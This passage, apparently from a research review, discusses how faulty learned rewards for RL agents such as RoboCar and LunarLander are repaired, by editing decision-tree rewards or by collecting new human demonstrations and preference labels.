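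To fix a faulty reward, researchers have usually changed the data and learned the reward again. Munzer and colleagues fixed the "unstack" reward by adding demonstrations with a different number of blocks, and Bewley and Lecue got better trees for FoodLava and LunarLander by spreading the labels over more of the training. For RoboCar, they recommend more balanced recordings or online learning. In an online run, the RoboCar tree did reward facing the goal, but an oracle had replaced the human labellers, so the improvement may not be due to online learning alone.

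Gómez Ruiz and colleagues came closest to a successful edit when they added a rule to stop their cart from staying on the left. But they had written that reward machine themselves, and they found the problem by watching agents rather than by reading the reward.

Fixing a learned reward may also take more than deleting the tests that cause its faults. Deleting the corridor and direction tests from the RoboCar tree would remove both faults, but every step more than 5.84 from the goal would then earn the same reward, so the reward would not guide a distant car. Somebody would need to add better tests, perhaps for touching obstacles or for more distance thresholds. The algorithm could then recalculate the leaf rewards from the existing labels.

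Two recent projects identify a gap in the reward and then collect new data from people to correct it, rather than having people edit the reward themselves. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names a feature that its reward doesn't specify well enough, and a person responds with new demonstrations. The explanations in the user study always named the right feature, so the study tests whether people can act on a correct diagnosis but not whether they can diagnose the problem themselves. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses preference labels instead. Its participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks, and the program chose each question based on their earlier answers.
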